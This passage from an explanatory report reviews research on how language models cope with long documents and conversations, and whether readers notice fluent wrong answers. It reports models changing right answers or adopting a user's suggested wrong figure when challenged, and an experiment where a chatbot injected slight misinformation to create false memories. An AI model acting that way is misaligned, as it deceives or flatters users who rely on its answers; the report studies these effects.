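| Longest input | About 30,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |
| Models in the main tests | Two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, three commercial ones | Five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
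| What hurt performance | Length, even when the model could recite the evidence | Rival answers, hardly ever length |

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Du and colleagues also found that models could still locate text in long inputs, which is all that Liu's task requires, but that they got worse at using what they had found. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning and describes the two explanations as "not exclusive".

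They do disagree about masking. Liu repeated the masked test on general-knowledge questions and found similar losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But when Liu masked the filler in the secret-code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points at 32,000 tokens, though it lost nothing when the filler was visible. Training never includes such long gaps in position numbers, so the unfamiliar input may have caused the loss.

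Blank space also seems to be an unusual input for the model. On general-knowledge questions with 4,096 tokens of padding, the same model scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with spaces, compared with 59.1% with no padding. This weakens the case that spaces are a harmless way to add length. That leaves the essays as the best evidence that length harms reasoning, but essays can distract the model. Settling the question would require testing reasoning with visible neutral text at 30,000 tokens or more, and Liu's version of that test stops at 4,096.

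Liu's main result has a different weakness. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a second code, and nothing in the input indicated which code was correct, so any reader would have had to guess. With one incorrect code added, an even split would leave the correct code with half of its original probability, but Qwen2.5-1.5B left it with about a quarter. With five incorrect codes, an even split would leave a sixth, but the model left about one twenty-sixth. The model therefore did worse than an even guess, but some of the loss was unavoidable.

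Statements of the same form about something other than the river did very little harm in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Liu could not measure their effect in longer inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a contradiction. In the lease example, notice periods for repairs and inspections are like the statements that did little harm, while a draft lease with an older notice period would contradict the current one. A person could usually tell which applies by checking the dates, but Liu's models had no dates to check.

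Both experiments also used models much weaker than today's best. Du and colleagues did test three commercial models with blank spaces, and found that their scores generally fell less than those of the small models. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved at mathematics. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the scores for two different tasks are identical at every length.

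Evidence on how competing text affects larger models is more limited. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares inputs of similar length in which the distractors' names resembled the target's to varying degrees. Accuracy tended to be lower when the names overlapped more. This pattern was clearer in GPT-4.1 and Gemma than in Claude, but each correlation is based on only four conditions. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks, found no obvious effect from changing the type of filler, for example from essays to computer code. This is roughly what one would expect if only text that closely resembles the target seriously reduces accuracy.

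Users can shorten the input if its length is causing errors, but removing old drafts and duplicates helps more if competing passages are the cause. Du and colleagues tested a method that might help in both cases. They asked the model to copy out the relevant passages, then gave it only those passages and the question. On mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method won't recover a passage that the model overlooks when copying.

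### A sudden drop at 43% of the window

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, January 2026) reports that a model's performance can hold steady as its input grows and then collapse. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, each with its passage at its natural length. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from about 0.56 when the passage filled 40% of the model's 128,000-token window to 0.30 when it filled 50%, and it didn't recover at greater lengths. They put the threshold at 43.2% of the window, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

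The evidence is too narrow to support a rule of thumb for every model, because it comes from one small model and one kind of task. The short passages came from a dataset called SQuAD and the long ones from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole stories, so comparing short with long is partly comparing two datasets. The change of dataset doesn't explain the drop, which occurs entirely among the NarrativeQA stories. But each story appears at only one length, and the longer stories may be harder to answer questions about for reasons other than their length.

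The threshold is also less precise than it looks. Wang and colleagues' five methods put it between 41.8% and 45.0% of the window, but all five used the same data, and most looked for a peak only between 30% and 60%. Llama's performance on the addition task collapsed at about 5% of its window. The point at which a model starts to fail evidently depends on the task, so a percentage of the window is a poor guide to it.

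### What current models do with a million tokens

OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for each of its two latest models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens within that model's 1,050,000-token window.

Long inputs also cost more. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI doubles its price for input once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. *You don't need long context* (2026) argues that models can do most long tasks about as well with short contexts if software compacts the text often enough.

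On some tests, models now use nearly the whole context window well. OpenAI's MRCR, one of the hardest retrieval tests, hides several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third poem about the same animal. One version has eight similar requests in a long input, and their order determines which reply is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 96.3% on inputs between 512,000 and one million tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs.

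| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, wider search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, wider search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
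| GraphNIAH | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% (200,000) | 60% (922,000) |

The GraphWalks test gives a model a long list of links between points in a network. The harder version asks which points the model would reach by following the links outwards, and the easier version asks which points lead directly to a given point. Agentpedia, which summarises Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier version at a million tokens and 79.4 on the harder one. The length was the same, so the difference comes from what the model had to do with the text.

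Other results from 2026 suggest that finding one item is now relatively easy for models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, long the standard test, as largely saturated for leading models. OOLONG, a newer test that is not saturated, requires models to draw conclusions from items throughout a long document, so a model that skips some of them may get the total wrong.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several models, including commercial ones, did quite well at 128,000 tokens, but all of them did much worse when the questions became harder. On *GraphNIAH*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. It struggled with the task itself, and a shorter document would not have helped. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash's drop from 71% to 60% could have been due to chance, given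 the number of questions.

Length still matters on some tasks, though. *LEAPS* (2026) covers 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy fell with length on tasks where a model had to learn a pattern from examples or track something that changed through the text, as one might track a warehouse's stock through a long list of deliveries and sales. Even the strongest models did not get a perfect score on the tracking tasks. Models with similar results on simpler recall tests differed here, so a high recall score doesn't guarantee that a model can follow a long record.

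The gap between advertised and usable length therefore varies by model and test. If a user wants a score of at least 90%, GPT-6 Astra can use almost its entire window on MRCR, and GPT-5.6 Sol can use about half of its window. Claude Mythos 5 reaches 90% on the harder GraphWalks task at 256,000 tokens but not at a million, while GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't reach it on GraphNIAH at any length tested. In its documentation, Anthropic similarly attributes its good long-context scores partly to "what's in context, not just how much fits".

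A 40,000-token lease is well within the range where today's best models reliably find single facts, so asking one of them for the notice period is probably safe. Asking for every obligation the lease places on the tenant is riskier, because the model has to collect items from all 60 pages and an incomplete list can look complete.

### Why an omission is hard to notice

Suppose the tenant asks for a summary instead, and the model leaves out a clause that lets the landlord end the lease early if the building is sold. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so the tenant could check each one against the lease and find no mistake.

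Checking for omissions also takes far more work than checking for inventions. The tenant can check a ten-sentence summary for inventions by looking up ten passages, but finding what it left out means reading the whole lease, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Illingworth had the invented 27% to react to. A missing finding would have given him nothing to react to, although as an author he might have noticed that a main point was absent. The tenant doesn't have that advantage, having not read the lease.

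Abstaining when unsure gives less protection when a model summarizes a long document than when it answers a question about someone's birthday. A request for a summary includes no specific question about the sale of the building that the model could decline to answer. If attention gave the clause about the sale little weight, the model may also have no signal that the summary is missing anything.

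An answer taken from the wrong clause is a little easier to catch, but only for someone who reads carefully. If the model gives the notice period for inspections as the notice period for ending the lease, a quick search for the number would find it in the document and seem to confirm the answer. The tenant has to read the surrounding sentence to see that the number applies to inspections.

A specific question helps somewhat because its answer is a claim the tenant can check. If the tenant asks whether the landlord can end the lease early and the model says no, the tenant can search the lease for words such as "terminate" and "sale". That might turn up the clause, but finding neither word wouldn't prove the model right, since the lease may use other words.

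Benchmarks can count omissions because their designers know what the answer should contain. Du and colleagues, and Liu, also scored models against known answers, so their results don't show how many readers would have noticed the same failures. For example, a tenant who has only a summary of the lease may not learn about an omitted clause until the landlord sells the building.

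## Long conversations: what the model loses and how users adapt

A conversation grows a little with every message, so users may not notice how long it has become. The model stores nothing of the conversation between replies, so the software sends it the whole exchange again each time, and every old message still takes up room in the context window.

Suppose Leila, who works for a charity, is using a chatbot to write a grant application. In her first message, she writes that the budget must stay under £50,000. The chatbot's context window holds 200,000 tokens. The product's standing instructions and tools take up 20,000 and her uploaded files take up 120,000, which leaves 60,000 for the conversation. If each exchange (her message and the reply) takes about 600 tokens, the window is full after about 100 exchanges.

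Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists million-token windows for the company's newest chat models. A window that size would hold more than 1,400 of Leila's exchanges.

Coding agents, in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision, fill a window much faster. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that file contents and command output often take up 70–80% of the available tokens. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 4,265 sessions with two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average request took 8.8 calls to the model, and each call typically added about 1,800 tokens. At that rate, four requests would use up Leila's 60,000 tokens.

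### What happens when the window is full

Products deal with the limit in several ways, and Leila's £50,000 condition fares differently under each.

| Method | What the software does | What Leila could lose | What she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Accepts no more messages | Everything she does not carry over to a new chat | A message that the chat has reached its maximum length |
| Truncation | Drops the oldest messages | The £50,000 limit, along with the rest of her first message | Possibly nothing |
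| Compaction | Replaces earlier messages with a summary | Any condition or reason that the summary omits | In Claude, sometimes a short notice |
| Stored memory | Saves selected facts for later chats | Facts it did not save, or later changes to them | Depends on the product |

Claude's chat app has moved from the first method towards the third. In *Ultimate Guide*, the newsletter writer limitededitionjonathan recalls long chats ending with the message that Claude had "hit the maximum length for this conversation". According to Anthropic's help pages, the app now automatically summarises earlier messages for paying users who have switched on code execution. Other users, and anyone who sends a very large first message, can still hit the limit and may have to start a new chat.

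During compaction, users may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". Leila could guess from this that a summary has replaced her older messages, but she couldn't tell whether it mentions the £50,000. Anthropic says the app keeps the full chat history and that Claude can still refer to it.

Having earlier information available helps only if the model looks for it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had chosen and confirmed an approach and started work on it before its context was first compacted into a summary. The summary kept none of the reasoning behind the decision, and the agent then treated the approach as impossible, even though the information it needed was still available. This is a single case with a simulated user who did not review the work carefully, but it shows how a summary can change a decision by leaving out the reason for it.

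Agents could check their summaries for lost information, but *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found only one that does. Google's Gemini CLI runs this check as an extra step after each summary.

Zhu and colleagues identified compactions by looking for sudden, lasting drops in the amount of text sent to the model. They found at least one in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, and they attribute the difference to Codex's smaller context window. Sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7. Each compaction summarizes text that already includes the previous summary, so losses can build up. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, about 66% would remain after four.

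About 86% of these compactions happened while the agent was in the middle of a task, not when the developer had just sent a message, so the developer may well have been doing something else. The logs come from only 43 developers, including the researchers, so other people's sessions may look different.

Stored memory carries information from one chat to the next. In the simplest design, which *PersistBench* (2026) says many products use, the software saves short statements about the user and puts all of them at the start of every new chat. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested two memory systems, Mem0 and MemU, and found that they left out more of the details needed for later questions as sessions grew longer. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that systems kept using facts the user had since changed or withdrawn. If the funder raised Leila's limit to £60,000, a memory system might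 have no record of any limit, or might still apply the old one.

### Errors after a few messages

Models can also lose track of a conversation when the context window is nearly empty. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) found large losses in conversations of under 20,000 tokens. Most of these conversations were under 8,000 tokens, a length Leila would reach after about 13 exchanges.

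Laban and colleagues took instructions from six kinds of standard test, such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and split each instruction into pieces. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user first says only that Josh has sold his home and asks for the profit, then gives the price, the repair costs and the rise in value in separate messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

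Models kept an average of 61% of their original scores when the instructions arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. Models kept 95% of their original scores when a single message listed all the pieces, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured aptitude by a model's score on a good run (the 90th percentile of its ten attempts at an instruction) and unreliability by the gap between that score and its score on a bad run (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones. The model could often still do the task, but its success was much harder to predict.

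The models often gave a full answer before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built later answers on those assumptions. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, just splitting each instruction in two lowered GPT-4o's score on its bad runs from 81 to 38.

The simulated users never objected when a model assumed something wrong. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) emphasizes this. It argues that models fail mainly because they misread what the user wants, rather than because they lack ability, and reports that rewriting the user's input recovered much of the loss. Real users who notice a wrong assumption can correct it, so their losses may be smaller. Their losses could also be larger, because real users change their minds and the scoring was generous, giving a model credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation.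 Laban and colleagues expect losses to be worse in real use, but simulations alone can't show that.

### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models still lose accuracy in long conversations, though less than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team retested with newer models. On Python programming, some models lost only 10–20%.

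Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Losses ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 points for the small open model Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, compared with about 28 in the original paper, so the set-up alone can change the figure considerably. Comparing models within the rerun is safer, and there Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o.

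*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used simulated users who did more than reveal details gradually. They also revised earlier details or switched to a related task that shared some of them, as when someone finds a restaurant and then makes a reservation. Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent.

| | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repair |
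|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Gradual disclosure lowered GPT-5.5's maths score by only 3 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on problems from the same source in Laban's test. The two tests split the problems differently, but the results suggest that newer models handle gradual disclosure much better. Switching tasks lowered GPT-5.5's scores on maths and databases more than gradual disclosure did. The software results come from only 50 problems, so a 6-point difference is three problems. Three other models scored zero on software repair after all three changes, and at least for GPT-5.1 this was largely because it ran out of tool calls.

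Giving models access to retrieved documents does not remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had this access and still lost 5.4 points on average when the question arrived in pieces. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-ups may have been harder to answer, so this drop is weaker evidence than one measured on the same task.

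Training seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught small open models to wait for the details before answering, using the answers they gave when instructions were complete as a guide. It concludes that better training can largely close the gap caused by incomplete instructions.

### "Are you sure?"

A user who suspects a mistake can challenge the model's answer. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how five models respond to such challenges. They used 2,511 maths word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that do not. After each reply, they tried three challenges in separate runs. The first asked "Are you sure?", the second asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, and the third suggested that the answer should be 36, a number chosen because it was never correct.

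The results below are for the problems that have an answer, and the ranges cover the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o rarely abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned many right ones. Because 95% of its first answers were right, it lost far more right answers than it gained. Out of 100 problems, it would get 95 right at first. After the challenge, it would keep about 54 of those and correct about 3 of the other 5, for a total of 57. Roughly nine in ten of the answers it changed would have been right before the challenge.

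Asking the model again is therefore no substitute for verification, because a changed answer is poor evidence that the first one was wrong, and the model may repeat an answer only because it rarely changes its answers.

Suggesting an answer can make a model less likely to correct its mistakes. On the problems with no answer, Claude corrected 34–46% of its mistakes after the two neutral challenges, but only 13% after the user suggested 36. It gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times. If Leila asks "Shouldn't the total be £48,000?", the model's agreement may be little evidence that she is right.

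The test covers only maths, and newer models have replaced all of these. The differences between models may matter more than the individual figures, because a user who has learned how one chatbot reacts to a challenge could easily misjudge another.

### What users do about it

Researchers know much less about how people adapt to context limits than about how they respond to hallucinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept an AI's answers. The evidence on context limits comes mostly from interviews and usage logs collected for other reasons, and none of it measures whether these limits change how much people trust a model. Laban and colleagues suggest that models getting lost in conversation is a likely reason for the low uptake of AI systems, but they did not test this with users.

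Some people start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about chatbot memory, with ChatGPT as the main example. Several thought that a model's memory lasted only as long as one chat, and this belief led users to open a new one when the model got stuck on a flawed instruction. Others had no clear idea how memory worked, and one was unsure whether the product had any. Starting a new chat is sensible, and Laban and colleagues recommend it, but the start is not completely clean if the product carries over stored memories.

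Developers may also start a new session for each task. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' logs contained a single request, though one in ten had 18 or more. The logs don't record why people ended a session, and many may have finished their task.

People who stay in a session often correct the agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This fits the simulations, in which models often made assumptions about missing details. But Baumann and colleagues did not separate forgotten instructions from other faults, and a language model did much of the labelling, so the 50.2% does not measure how often context limits cause trouble.

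The evidence for restating instructions is better, although it comes from simulations. When Laban and colleagues' simulated user repeated all the earlier details in every message, scores improved by 15–20% but stayed below those for a single complete instruction. Tack and colleagues restated the user's full current request at every turn. On database queries with a change of task, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when everything came in one message. In both tests, software restated the details without omissions, whereas Leila would have to remember the £50,000 limit herself or keep a note of it.

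Limitededitionjonathan describes "emergency summary handoffs", in which some users had Claude summarise a chat before it reached the limit, then pasted the summary into a new one. Anthropic recommends its projects feature, which stores instructions and files outside any single chat and loads only the relevant parts. Neither gives figures on how many people use these methods.

In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the main agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works on part of the job. In 28%, it used a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. Dividing tasks and storing instructions are common, but the agent often does both by itself, so the figures are weak evidence of what users choose to do.

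Starting a new chat also loses the useful parts of the old one. Li and colleagues tested something similar by replacing all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since models did not always give the same result when the researchers repeated a run. Still, the figures support restarting only once a conversation has gone wrong. If Leila's draft budget comes to £58,000 and the model keeps justifying that total, she would probably do better to open a new chat and put every condition in the first message. If the draft is still on track, restarting risks making it worse.

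## Fluent wrong answers: experiments on whether readers notice

Leila could miss a lost budget limit, and the tenant could miss an omitted clause, because nothing they could see would reveal the problem. That explanation doesn't apply to readers who know the subject well. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands ran an experiment with readers who had all passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. They read chatbot conversations that varied in how fluent the language was and in whether the chatbot hallucinated.

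According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. The quiz makes ignorance of the books a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a person can pass a quiz without knowing the particular facts that a chatbot gets wrong.

### What equal ratings can mean

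Equal ratings don't show that the readers missed the errors. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7. In every column, the fluent, wrong chatbot gets the same score as the curt, correct one, as in the Radboud result.

| | Errors go unnoticed | Fluency makes up for errors | Fluency hides errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and correct | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Fluent but wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
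| Curt but correct | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and wrong | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If fluency makes up for errors, readers notice the mistakes and take a point off, then give it back for good writing. If fluency hides errors, readers take off two points when the chatbot is curt and none when it is eloquent. Only the second pattern would mean that good writing stops people from noticing mistakes. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the fluent chatbot's ratings with and without hallucinations, or by asking readers to mark the sentences they think are false. A high rating alone isn't enough, because a reader who has spotted a mistake may still give one.

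The usual explanation for results like this is that readers take fluency as a sign of competence. This is reasonable with human writers, since someone who writes easily about hobbit family trees has probably picked up both the phrasing and the facts by reading the books closely. But a language model can write just as smoothly about a fact it never learned.

The Radboud experiment tests this explanation fairly directly because the researchers varied the language itself. But readers may also rate a curt chatbot lower because it is unpleasant to deal with, without thinking it less knowledgeable.

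### A chatbot that seems less like a machine

A friendly manner might also work by making people less suspicious. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 participants and a chatbot that gave false health information. The participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a set of samples, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

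Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds that the researchers had scripted the dialogue. In the more conversational version, the assistant, called Aida, greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds, which left people little time to reconsider them.

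Participants found the information more credible when it came from the conversational version. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The friendly style did not strengthen the opposite assumption, that machines are accurate and objective. This counts against the idea that participants mistook fluency for competence, at least in this experiment, because that mistake should have made them think Aida was more accurate.

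The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Liao and Sundar assigned the conversational style at random, but they could only measure how mechanical Aida seemed, so someone who already trusted Aida for another reason might have described it as less mechanical afterwards. In an earlier conference version of the paper, which had the same design and number of participants, they instead attributed the extra trust to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot that seems like another person probably also seems less mechanical, but the experiment doesn't clearly favour either.

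The experiment also tested whether a verification tool would help. One group had no tool, one saw only a cue, one had to run a check before continuing, and one could choose whether to run it. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while Век describes it as a verification button that didn't work. Both report that the cue alone did little to reduce trust. Participants who used the tool to check whether evidence supported the false claims rightly found them less credible.

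Of the 122 people who could choose whether to run the check, 61 ran it. If a tool helps only those who use it, making it optional would lose about half its benefit. The loss could be greater if the people who skip the check are the ones who trust the chatbot most.

Every participant saw false information, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a friendly style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more accepting of both. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) can separate these possibilities because their 419 participants saw genuine content, minor hallucinations or major ones, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate.

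### When readers forget where a claim came from

A chatbot can also influence a reader who doesn't particularly trust it, if the reader remembers a claim but forgets its source. *When Hallucinations Travel* presents two preregistered studies of this source confusion, with 295 and 242 participants. The participants reviewed standardized information about medicines, received an AI reply and then chose a medicine. The researchers varied how severe the hallucination in the reply was. Unlike the people who talked to Aida, these participants had already seen evidence they could compare with the chatbot's answer.

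In the 295-person study, stronger hallucinations changed how people understood one risk and how they weighed a medicine's speed against how long it lasted. Stronger hallucinations also increased source confusion, especially when the chatbot invented a causal mechanism.

An invented mechanism may be especially confusing because it connects a false claim to something the reader already knows. Suppose an information sheet gives the speed of two medicines, and a chatbot falsely adds that the faster one strains the heart because it enters the blood so quickly. The claim about the heart seems to follow from the speed the reader saw, so the reader may later remember both as stated or implied on the sheet. An isolated figure, such as the 27% in Illingworth's summary, has no such connection.

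In the other study, participants explained their choice aloud, so the researchers could see how they used the false claims in their reasoning. After stronger hallucinations, people used more of the chatbot's false content, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original evidence. When they later recalled the interaction, they also reasoned less well about where their information had come from. The false content affected how people reasoned about their choice more than what they passed on to others or how they reflected afterwards.

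This result may seem surprising, since a bigger error should be easier to catch. It may partly be because a stronger hallucination gives people more to use. People can repeat an invented mechanism only if the reply contains one, so greater uptake alone doesn't show that they were less careful. The drop in critical evaluation is better evidence that they were.

The researchers varied what the replies claimed, so while fluency may have made all the replies more convincing, it doesn't explain why the stronger hallucinations had more influence.

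*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot inserted slight misinformation into its conversations with users. These users formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

Source confusion makes the usual advice to check what a chatbot says less useful, because people can follow it only for claims they remember as coming from the chatbot. Someone who thinks the claim about the heart came from the information sheet sees no reason to check it, and could truthfully say in a survey that they don't trust AI for medical advice.

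### Do explanations help people judge an answer?

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning, which might help readers catch mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on high-school graduates, who knew enough maths and science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly.

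The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers. Someone guessing at random would have a gap of about zero.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
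|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted almost 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as in the group who saw arguments for and against. Even the summaries were associated with accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from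 wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, and lowest, at 40.9%, for those who saw both sides. Every kind of explanation was therefore associated with less false trust than the answer alone. In their introduction, however, they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

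These differences are also uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The group shown two-sided arguments rejected wrong answers only 7 points more often than the group shown no explanation. If the two formats were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The larger difference in accepting right answers is more likely to be real. This experiment doesn't establish that two-sided arguments work best, though a bigger one might.

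The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that explanations can persuade without informing. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, and the reasoning trace only 56.5% of the time. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments to justify R1's answers after R1 had given them. Participants mistook these justifications for accounts of how R1 had reached its answers.

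When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This fits the idea that people check an answer less carefully when its explanation reads well. But participants rated the trace's helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

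Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, far more than a good chatbot gets wrong on ordinary questions. If 90 of 100 answers were right, as in the earlier example, a reader who accepted answers at the same rates as the people who saw no explanation would accept about 54 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and reject 36 right ones. About 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% for Anna, who accepts everything. Judgments that are only slightly better than chance therefore help a reader very little. This isn't a forecast, because people who knew that the model was usually right would presumably accept more answers.

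### Someone else's conversation, no stake, nothing to look up

The experiments differ in what readers had to go on and in what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | What readers could check against | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Radboud University | Their own knowledge of *The Lord of the Rings* | Ratings of the chatbot |
| Liao and Sundar | For some, a verification tool | Trust and credibility |
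| *When Hallucinations Travel* | Information they had already reviewed | Understanding, spoken reasoning and memory for sources |
| Palod and colleagues | What they remembered of school maths and science | Judgments of right and wrong answers |

People don't usually encounter chatbots by reading someone else's conversation. They mostly ask about things they don't know, so a real user is often less able to spot an error than a Tolkien fan reading about Tolkien. But people who ask their own question know what they meant, which can help them notice when the answer misses the point. The participants who talked to Aida chose from sample prompts and got scripted replies, so their conversation was only partly their own.

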